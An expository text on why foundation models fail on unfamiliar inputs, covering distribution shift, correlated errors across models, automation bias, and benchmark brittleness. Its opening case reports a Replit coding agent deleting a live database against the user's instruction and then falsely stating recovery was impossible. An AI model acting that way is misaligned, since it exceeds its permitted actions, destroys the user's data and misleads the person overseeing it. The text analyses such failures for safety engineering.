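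### A software agent and a live database

A software agent is a language model that can run commands as well as write text. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

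Here a foundation model did real but temporary damage, and nobody was physically hurt. The same mistake in a hospital's prescription system could be much worse. No attacker was involved, and the cause of the deletion is unclear. The agent's messages mentioned panic at an empty query result, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is generated text and may not describe the actual cause. The public record consists largely of Lemkin's posts and Replit's response, so it is less reliable than a recall report.

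The four cases support premise 4 unevenly. None documents a death or injury caused by a foundation model's failure on an unfamiliar input. The driving case comes closest to the premise as worded, because the cars operated among road workers and the failures kept recurring. The robot experiments show that dangerous actions are possible, but not that anyone is likely to provoke them outside a laboratory. For a safety engineer, this evidence is enough to justify precautions, because hazards should be found before they injure people, but it is too limited to estimate how many people such failures have hurt or will hurt.

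### Comparing models with people

Doctors and drivers also fail on unusual cases. If a model fails less often than they do, delaying its use until it is fully robust could lead to more deaths. A 2026 study by Microsoft considerably strengthens this objection.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system works through a case in stages, as a doctor would. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and which examinations and tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results come in. A coordinating program organises this work as a discussion among a simulated panel of experts.

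The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) describes a test of Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for those with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

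These results are direct evidence against the assumption that people do better on unusual cases. Out of 100 such cases, the system would misdiagnose 17, compared with 64 for a physician with references. A hospital that rejected the system because it sometimes fails on rare diseases, and relied on physicians instead, would misdiagnose more patients with those diseases.

The physicians in the study were generalists, but specialists or teams would usually handle such cases in a hospital, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The cases were also simulated, though Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study from the same hospital and Harvard Medical School that used actual emergency cases. Researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses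 at three points between arrival and admission, and the model matched or often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

A case that is unusual for a doctor may be ordinary for a model, which may have read thousands of reports on a disease that most doctors never see. A well-written journal case also resembles those reports in form. Conversely, replacing an exam answer with "None of the other answers" doesn't change the medicine, but it nearly halved the number of questions Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly. Comparing doctors and models on rare diseases is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on a badly scanned referral letter or a patient who describes symptoms in slang.

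An overall improvement in driving safety can still leave some people worse off. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in describing the recalls. In an invented example, human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, two of them road workers, while robotaxis covering the same distance would kill ten, five of them road workers. The robotaxis would save 90 lives a year but more than double the deaths among road workers. No road worker was hurt in the reported incidents, but the example shows how California could reasonably ban the cars from freeways even if Waymo's statistics are right. The ban stopped the use in which the cars kept failing and left the rest of the service running.

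Comparison with people thus changes what premise 4 can justify. A hospital or regulator has a reason to accept a model that sometimes fails dangerously if the alternative fails more. It still has reason to find out where the model fails, because the hospital can then send those cases to a person and keep the model's advantage on the others.

### Whether people and fallbacks catch the errors

Premise 4 also requires that nothing catch the failure in time, but sometimes something does. Lemkin recovered the database because there was a backup and he didn't believe the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. The cars in the closed freeway lanes hit nobody, although it isn't clear how much of this was due to their other safety functions, the workers or luck.

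Waymo's cars have an automatic fallback of the kind engineers recommend, a separate layer of onboard software that checks each path the learned model proposes. The cars still entered closed lanes. Waymo has not explained publicly why the check did not prevent this, but one possibility is that both the model and the check failed to detect the closures, in which case a path into a closed lane may have looked clear. The July remedy also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. This help can shorten the period of danger, but it begins only after the car has made the mistake.

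In medicine, the usual fallback is a doctor. Bedi and colleagues recommend restricting language models to supportive roles under human oversight until the models can handle novel cases. This works only if the doctor notices when the model is wrong, and there is evidence that doctors often don't. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

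In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a standard category that indicates how suspicious it looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%.

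The effect could undo most of the benefit of a second reader. If a pneumonia detector and a radiologist each miss 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of cases are missed by both. If the radiologist instead misses 80% of the cases the detector missed, that share rises to 8%. The mammography figures don't translate directly into rates of missed disease, because a wrong category is not always a missed cancer and the experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make. A product that is rarely wrong might be easier to supervise because it makes fewer errors, or harder because users get out of the habit of checking.

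Experience helped in the mammography study, and better design might help too. A hospital could ask radiologists to record their own reading before they see the model's, which would keep the two judgements more independent. Automation bias therefore does not prove premise 4 for every use, although the presence of a human is not enough to refute it. A hospital has to measure how often the radiologist and the model miss the same cases.

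### One base model behind many applications

If products built on the same foundation model inherit a flaw from it, they may fail at the same time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* called the trend behind this homogenisation, meaning that the same few methods and models come to support a wide range of applications. For example, a hospital's triage assistant and an insurer's claims checker may look unrelated to their users but could run on the same language model.

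The effect is easiest to see with probabilities. Suppose ten hospitals each use a model that fails on a certain input with probability 1%. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 whether the models are independent or identical. The chance that all ten fail is very different:

- if the models fail independently, it is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰;
- if the hospitals share one model and it fails for all of them or none, it is 1%.

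Sharing a model also makes failure-free days more common. With independent models, the chance that at least one of the ten hospitals has a failure on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With a shared model it is 1%, but any failure affects every hospital at once.

Hospitals that share a model can make the same mistake at the same time. Whether this is worse than failing at different times depends on the kind of harm. If each failure injures one patient and the hospitals don't affect one another, ten injuries on one day are no worse in total than ten spread over several months. Simultaneous failures do more harm when the hospitals would otherwise compensate for one another. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis at one hospital may go to another for a second opinion, which is useless if the second hospital's model makes the same mistake. An outbreak of a new disease that one hospital misses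 may be obvious to its neighbours, unless they all rely on the same model. A shared model also lets an attacker reuse one successful input in many places.

Identical systems can also be easier to repair, because one correction works for all of them. Waymo finished updating every car capable of driverless operation within two weeks of starting in June, whereas nobody can retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. The seven cars that entered a construction zone on 18 May show that identical systems can make the same mistake, but because they are copies of one product, they are weak evidence about the more common situation in which different companies adapt the same base model in different ways.

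Several studies have measured how much different models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models that came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for those factors.

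The one-third baseline probably exaggerates how similar the models are, because exam writers design some wrong answers to be tempting, and two people might independently choose the same one. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how alike their mistakes are but not how often they make mistakes together, which matters more for the ten hospitals.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell in perfect step and 0 would mean they had no linear relation. The average was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data. They cite a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human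 forecasters, taken from earlier work.

Even good forecasters are likely to have highly correlated errors. If three models each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by the same amount, though 10% may have been a sensible estimate. The human figures also come from other research, which did not use the same 568 questions. The study is better evidence that the three models make forecasts in similar ways than that they share a defect.

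Even so, these results complicate premise 5. Models from different companies can have similar errors, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods, so a hospital that avoids its neighbour's supplier may gain less independence than it expects. Sharing a base model also does not guarantee identical failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same individuals. The results for systems that shared a foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. The inference in premise 5 is therefore too strong. A common base model is one reason to expect failures to coincide, but whether they do has to be checked for the applications in question.

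The same check is needed when one model supervises another. If two models each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two systems each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about 50 in 10,000. In that case, a developer who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 50.

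## Whether broadly trained models still meet unfamiliar inputs

Premise 1 is that deployed models receive inputs that their tests did not represent. This is easy to accept for a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays. It is harder to accept for a language model trained on much of the internet. Its training data include medical textbooks, court rulings and recipes in many languages, and it is difficult to name a kind of input that they certainly lack. Perhaps no input is out of distribution for such a model, and the concept applies only to an older kind of machine learning.

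*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs blurry for language models trained on web-scale text. To obtain text that was certainly new to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a small model trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, and then added typos to the test stories. Outsiders cannot be certain that text is new to a commercial model whose developer keeps the training data private.

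The objection is weaker than it looks, however, because premise 1 is about tests, and any test set is tiny compared with the internet. A model may have seen a kind of input in training and still handle it badly without any benchmark revealing this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the task rule, the style of prompts, the tools a model can use and the safety policy can all change after pretraining. A model can also look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Premise 1 therefore holds if read literally. It is less clear whether unfamiliarity still causes failures in broadly trained models, and this depends partly on what counts as unfamiliar.

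### Four definitions of unfamiliar

An input can count as out-of-distribution if its kind is rare in the training data. Outsiders usually have to estimate how rare it is. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted public code repositories labelled with the name of a programming language. They found 684,596 for Python and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays.

Under a second definition, an input is unfamiliar if it comes from a source, such as a hospital, website or artistic medium, that supplied none of the training data. This is often easy to check from records, but data from a new source may look just like the training data.

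A third is based on when a document was written. Nothing written after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, can be in those data. This is the only one of the four that an outsider can often verify with certainty, although most new documents closely resemble old ones.

Finally, an input may combine familiar parts in a new way. For *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) generated pictures of this kind, such as one of a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup.

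Suppose someone photographs a dragonfly on a teacup today and uploads the picture to a website whose older photographs are in a model's training data. The picture comes from a familiar source, but it is newer than the training data and shows an unfamiliar combination of objects. The training data probably contain many dragonflies and many teacups but few pictures of the two together, so whether the picture is rare depends on whether one counts the objects or the combination. The model may well recognise the dragonfly anyway.

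In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a different approach for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by asking how well a model's training covered the meaning of an object, whatever its category. An object may be unfamiliar because it has little to do with the main scene or because it has an unusual form. They found such cases using other models' scores for how well an image matches a label, and people then checked the selection. Ten leading models did notably worse on the resulting set of about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, even though the categories were common. Some of that decline comes from the selection method, because similar models had already matched these items poorly.

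The right definition of an unfamiliar input depends on how the model is used. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere should worry most about inputs that come from a different source than the training data, while a service that answers questions about the news should worry about inputs from after the training data was collected. Anyone who claims that a model is robust to unfamiliar inputs should therefore specify which kind they mean.

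### Effective robustness

Models are usually less accurate on shifted data, but comparing the sizes of their accuracy drops can mislead, because a model that is better on familiar data also tends to be better on shifted data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers. Model A scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for A.

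Their solution, effective robustness, compares each model with what is normal for its standard accuracy. They first plot the two accuracies of many ordinary models and fit a line. Since accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, they fit it on a transformed scale, the logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If x is a model's standard accuracy, the line predicts a shifted accuracy β(x), where

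logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b,

and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. The effective robustness of a model f is the distance between its actual shifted accuracy and the prediction:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f).

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. Model A's odds on the standard test are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so the fit predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the shifted test, or 66.7% accuracy. A scored 75%, so its effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. Model B's odds on the standard test are 9 to 1, so the fit predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy. B scored 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

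A hospital choosing between the two might still prefer B, which makes slightly fewer errors on the shifted data. Effective robustness measures whether a method does more than raise accuracy in general, and it can rise while a model gets worse. Taori and colleagues found this with networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. These networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test that used neighbouring video frames, but for one common network design, the training reduced accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

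### Why CLIP looked so robust

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found little effective robustness in 204 models, which they evaluated in 213 test conditions based on the ImageNet photographs. Robustness to synthetic shifts, such as added noise, often did not carry over to natural shifts, which use unmodified images collected in a different way. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, but it left most of the accuracy gap. It was also unreliable, since one network trained on 300 million images did no better than the baseline.

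A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accuracy on the Line* that the relation between familiar and shifted accuracy was very regular. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For most of the shifts they list, a straight line on a similar transformed scale explained over 97% of the variation in shifted accuracy. One exception, important for medicine, was slides of breast cancer tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new ones.

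Earlier in 2021, CLIP was an exception to this pattern on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported that CLIP, which can classify photographs without further training on the task, shrank the gap between accuracy on standard and shifted test images by up to 75%. For example, CLIP lost 6 points on a newly collected version of the test, while most ImageNet models lost 12.

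In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five differences between CLIP and earlier models that might explain CLIP's robustness. To isolate the effect of learning from text, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on these texts and another on ordinary labels, using the same images. Training on the texts did not make the model more robust. The main cause of CLIP's robustness was the variety of its training images. The amount of data, the wording of the labels and the training objective contributed little or nothing.

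Varied training data might help a model by teaching it features that work on kinds of images it has never seen, or simply by including the kinds it will be tested on. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) favoured the first explanation, because removing the training images most similar to the test images hardly hurt CLIP's performance. But the remaining data still included many drawings and paintings that did not closely match any test image.

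Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed these as well. They labelled thousands of web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar renditions, and assembled 57 million images that were almost all photographs. A CLIP model trained on these scored 17.8% on cleaned tests of renditions, while one trained on 57 million randomly chosen web images scored 39.6%. The first model was slightly better on photographs. Models trained on as few as 4 million images showed a similar relative loss on renditions. Replacing 13 million photographs in the 57-million-image set with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8%.

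This experiment is the best available test of the claim that no inputs are unfamiliar to broadly trained models. The original CLIP did well on drawings largely because its training data included them. Broad training therefore benefits users by reducing the number of unfamiliar inputs, but it improves performance much less on those that remain. The experiment covered one family of image models and one kind of distribution shift, so it does not show how much performance today's much larger models would lose on unfamiliar inputs.

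CLIP's apparent robustness also depends on which test counts as familiar. ImageNet is familiar input for a model trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on web images. The web-trained model's ImageNet score therefore understates its ability, which makes its accuracy on shifted tests look surprisingly high. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) corrected for this by predicting accuracy on shifted tests from two familiar tests, one for each training source. With this correction, the average effective robustness of CLIP-type models trained on LAION, a web dataset, fell from 5.96 points to zero. The method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

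### What pretraining can and cannot repair

A company may fine-tune a foundation model on narrow or misleading data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs missing from the fine-tuning data but does not remove biases in those data.

They derive the rule from a simple classifier, logistic regression, which gives each feature of the input a weight and adds up the results. During training, each example changes the weights only for features that are present in it. Suppose all the fine-tuning photographs were taken by day. A feature that measures darkness is then zero in every one of them, so its weight never changes and keeps the value that pretraining gave it. At night, this value affects the answer, and good pretraining can help. For directions in which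 the fine-tuning data do vary, training arrives at the same weights wherever it started. In symbols,

final weights = weights set by the fine-tuning data + the part of the initial weights that those data do not touch.

If 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the classifier will learn to use the setting as a clue to the animal, however good its pretraining was. It may then mistake a dog on a sofa for a cat, even though the fine-tuning data included some indoor dogs.

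Large neural networks are more complicated but behaved in much the same way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs to create two shifts that introduced something new, such as upside-down images, and two that only changed how often familiar things appeared or appeared together. Pretrained models showed substantial effective robustness to the first pair and almost none to the second. On the newly collected version of ImageNet, which looks much like the original, none of 55 pretrained models gained more than 1.80 points. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

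A hospital could run into the same problem if its staff use a portable X-ray machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds. A fine-tuned model might learn to treat the look of a portable image as a sign of pneumonia. If the hospital later uses the machine for routine checks too, the model will raise false alarms on images that look familiar. A larger pretrained model would probably make the same mistake.

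Better fine-tuning data can help, and pretraining reduces the amount needed. In a well-known collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models that learn to recognise blond hair also use gender as a clue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited a few dozen photographs of women, changing only the hair colour in each. Fine-tuning on just 64 images, half of them edited, produced a more robust model than fine-tuning on the whole collection. The small set contained no men, but pretraining helped the model extrapolate to them.

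Combining pretraining with a method for reducing bias also made models more robust on satellite images than either did alone. The two mostly corrected different errors. The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and some world regions were underrepresented.

### Recent models on unfamiliar inputs

Pathology offers an example of natural shift in current foundation models. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves traces in the images that are unrelated to disease. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models pretrained on such images. The models' internal representations grouped images more by medical centre than by biology. When classifiers built on these representations got a cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled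 images of another cancer type from the same centre.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a follow-up study of 20 pathology models. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Standardising the colours and statistically correcting for the centre did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported that training specifically against stain and scanner differences raised every tested model's robustness score by 0.048 to 0.366, with the scores converging at around 0.9. Developers can therefore repair much of this weakness once they know its source. However, the scores measure the models' internal representations, not how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

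Language models have trouble with rare material, at least when they must answer directly. Sharma and Chopra gave five leading models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in five obscure languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts with error messages. These languages are also difficult by design (Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands), so the low scores reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

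A few months later, most of the collapse disappeared for the strongest models. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), the models worked as agents that could edit files and run their programs any number of times. Across four of the obscure languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. The six agents in the study had scored within 6.6 points of one another on a standard test of ordinary software work, so those scores were little help in predicting this difference.

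The best agents often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers prohibited this, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 out of 80 problems to 29. An agent can thus sometimes turn an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which is a serious objection to the idea that unfamiliar inputs must lead to failure. But these agents could test and correct each program before submitting it, while a self-driving car approaching an unusual construction zone can't safely try several paths before choosing one.

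New combinations of familiar things also cause errors. Sivakumar and colleagues had a language model add details to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", discarded implausible captions, and generated an image from each of the others. An object detector checked that the dragonfly was still there. Of the images that passed, they kept the one that was hardest for a weaker model, and repeated the process up to three times. Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and by about 23% for vision-language models. The results show that such failures exist and carry over to stronger models, but not how often users would meet them, because the images are artificial and were selected for their difficulty.

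### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to warn when a model meets an input it cannot handle. It calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score might measure how far the input lies from the training data in the model's internal representation, or how uncertain the model's answer is. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, for example, describes training a small additional model on how a language model's internal activity changes from layer to layer, then using it to spot unusual inputs. After an alarm, a hospital can send the flagged image to a radiologist, or a car can slow down and stop.

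A confident error is more dangerous than a hesitant one because it gives people no reason to intervene. A model's own confidence is a poor safeguard against such errors. For example, a simple pneumonia classifier adds up the evidence in an image into a number z and reports the probability 1 / (1 + e^−z). If z is 2, it reports 88%. If a faulty scanner produces an image with extreme values that raise z to 10, it reports 99.995%. The classifier is more certain because the image is further from its training data.

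A separate detector also makes mistakes. Suppose one input in 100 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it will flag 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so only about 14% of its flags are correct. The other 20 unfamiliar inputs pass unflagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

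In their review of detection in autonomous systems, Hodge and colleagues use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions that a safety case covers. Detectors monitor whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold while the system is in use, and the developers must decide in advance how the system will respond to an alarm. A detector can reveal a blurred camera or fog thicker than anyone planned for, but it cannot make the system safe in those conditions.

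Hodge and colleagues also describe two kinds of gap inside the domain. A traffic sign may be so rare in the training images that the car's model does not learn it. Or the model may fail to learn a sign because its developers chose training settings for the best overall score. In the second case, a detector that measures distance from the training data may not flag the sign, because it may be close to that data. The same is true of the dog on the sofa and the routine portable X-ray, so detectors of this type are likely to miss the errors that pretraining does not fix.

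According to the review, the operational design domain of a car that can drive anywhere is the whole real world. Every failure therefore occurs within the domain the car was promised to handle. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot face a similar difficulty if they invite people to ask it anything. They can still build detectors for unusual text, but they have not specified any limits beyond which the system should stop.

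## Why an average score does not bound the worst case

Premise 2 is that average scores do not show how models fail on inputs their tests leave out. A good average can also hide serious failures on inputs the test does include, if those inputs are a small enough share of the total.

### Average, worst-group and worst-case risk

Let r(x) be the probability that a model fails on input x, and P(x) the frequency with which x occurs. The average risk weights each input by its frequency:

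average risk = Σ P(x) · r(x), summed over all inputs x.

A benchmark score estimates one minus this number, provided the benchmark contains the same mix of inputs as actual use. For the worst-group risk, one divides the inputs into groups, such as the X-rays from each scanner in a hospital, and takes the group on which the model does worst:

worst-group risk = the largest value, over all groups g, of the average of r(x) within g.

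The worst-case risk is the highest failure probability on any single input in a set S that the model is supposed to handle:

worst-case risk = the largest value of r(x) for x in S.

A low average risk limits how common failures can be. If the average risk is ε, a group that makes up a share w of the inputs can have a risk of at most ε / w. A pneumonia detector that is wrong on 1% of X-rays can be wrong on at most 2% of those from a scanner that supplies half the X-rays. But it can be wrong on every image from a portable machine that supplies 1% of them, as long as it makes no errors elsewhere. A single image is a much smaller share than that, so the average sets no limit on the worst case.

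The hospital could measure the detector's performance on images from the portable machine, but a random test set of 1,000 images would include only about ten of them. A detector that is wrong on 10% of such images would still get all ten right about a third of the time. The hospital would have to collect more of these images on purpose, which requires knowing in advance that the portable machine matters.

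### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A always succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and always fails on the other ten, while model B has a 90% chance of succeeding on each one. Both average 90%, so a benchmark that tests each request once will give them similar scores.

If someone picks a request at random and tries it five times, the chance that all five attempts succeed is 90% for A and 0.9⁵, or about 59%, for B. The chance that at least one succeeds is 90% for A and 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, for B.

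A programmer who can test each piece of generated code and try again would prefer B. A company that feeds a model's answers straight into other software, where one bad answer in five could spoil the result, would prefer A. A's failures are also easier to plan for. A pharmacy that identifies the ten questions A always gets wrong can send them to a pharmacist, but B might fail on any question. But B's worst-case risk is only 10%, compared with 100% for A, and repetition can reduce it. If B's errors are independent, taking the majority answer from five attempts raises its success rate to about 99%, while A's stays the same.

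### The same question in other words

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. To find out where, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, asked models the same questions in different words. They used a language model to reword questions from six benchmarks, discarded near-copies, and kept a rewording only if other language models judged that it meant exactly the same thing. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on about 97% to 98% of them. Each question had at least five wordings, typically seven to ten. The study covered more than twenty models, 18 to 21 on each benchmark.

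For each question, the researchers calculated *a*, the share of wordings that a model answered correctly. If a user tries *k* wordings at random, the chance that the model answers all of them correctly is the average of *aᵏ* over the questions, and the chance that it answers at least one correctly is the average of 1 − (1 − *a*)*ᵏ*. These are the same calculations as for A and B. The table gives the median across models, in per cent.

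| Benchmark | Subject | Accuracy on the original wording | Solved under every wording | Solved under at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| BFCL | Using software tools | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 |
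| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

On GSM8K, median accuracy was 93.8%, but the median model solved all seven wordings of only 77.8% of the questions. If models were like A, the second figure would also be 93.8%. If they were like B, with the same chance of success on every question, they would solve all seven wordings of only about 64% of the questions. The actual result is roughly halfway between, so models fail some questions consistently and others unpredictably.

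Part of the gap is noise, because even identical prompts do not always produce identical answers. Repeating the GSM8K test changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results. Wording also has its own effect. In a smaller experiment with four models on three benchmarks, 11 of 12 comparisons showed more disagreement between answers when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings.

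Some pairs of real models are much like A and B. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average across wordings on MMLU, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points more likely to succeed on all five wordings and 9.3 points less likely to succeed on at least one. Among 118 pairs with nearly equal averages, a different model did better on each measure in 53% of cases. Most of these differences were slight, though, and the models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 pairs.

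Larger models were usually more dependable. Across ten comparisons between a model and the next size up, average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.0% to 94.6%, and the share of questions solved under every wording rose from 67.7% to 81.0%. Switching on a reasoning mode had mixed results in six Qwen3 models. It raised the share solved under every wording from 70.5% to 78.3% on GSM8K but lowered it by 10.9 points on MMLU, where average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. One of the six, Qwen3 8B, gained 6.2 points of average accuracy on MMLU, yet the share it solved under every wording fell.

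The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-Mini, were well below the current frontier, so the percentages may be quite different for the strongest models. A language model wrote the rewordings, which may be tidier than what people type. Testing more wordings could only reduce the share of questions that a model solves under all of them.

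### Typos and stray characters

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested messier changes in *Brittlebench*. They introduced typos, split and merged words, put stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around prompts, added irrelevant context such as a persona, and paraphrased questions. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the altered prompt still contained all the information needed to answer.

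These changes reduced average performance by up to about 21%, with the largest loss occurring when stray characters surrounded Llama 3.1 8B's prompts. Larger commercial models were also affected. The most damaging word-level change on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by an average of 9.3. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under three word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both models have since had several successors.

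Changes of this kind can also alter which model looks best. Applying one type of change to a benchmark altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, lowered most of the models' scores by about one point or less, with GPT-5 the main exception at 5.7. This is compatible with the results of Faghih and colleagues, because changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average. If a paraphrase turns eight correct answers into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into correct ones, average accuracy does not change, although 16 questions have a different result. Averaging over reworded questions therefore has the same weakness as averaging over the originals.

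Both studies tested a limited number of variations, so the worst result each found shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad. A deliberate search would probably find something worse.

### How many trials a rare failure requires

An ordinary test can detect failures that affect one request in ten or one in a hundred. Rarer failures need far more trials. If a model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough successes that such a run would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were p or higher:

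(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A perfect score on 1,000 questions therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

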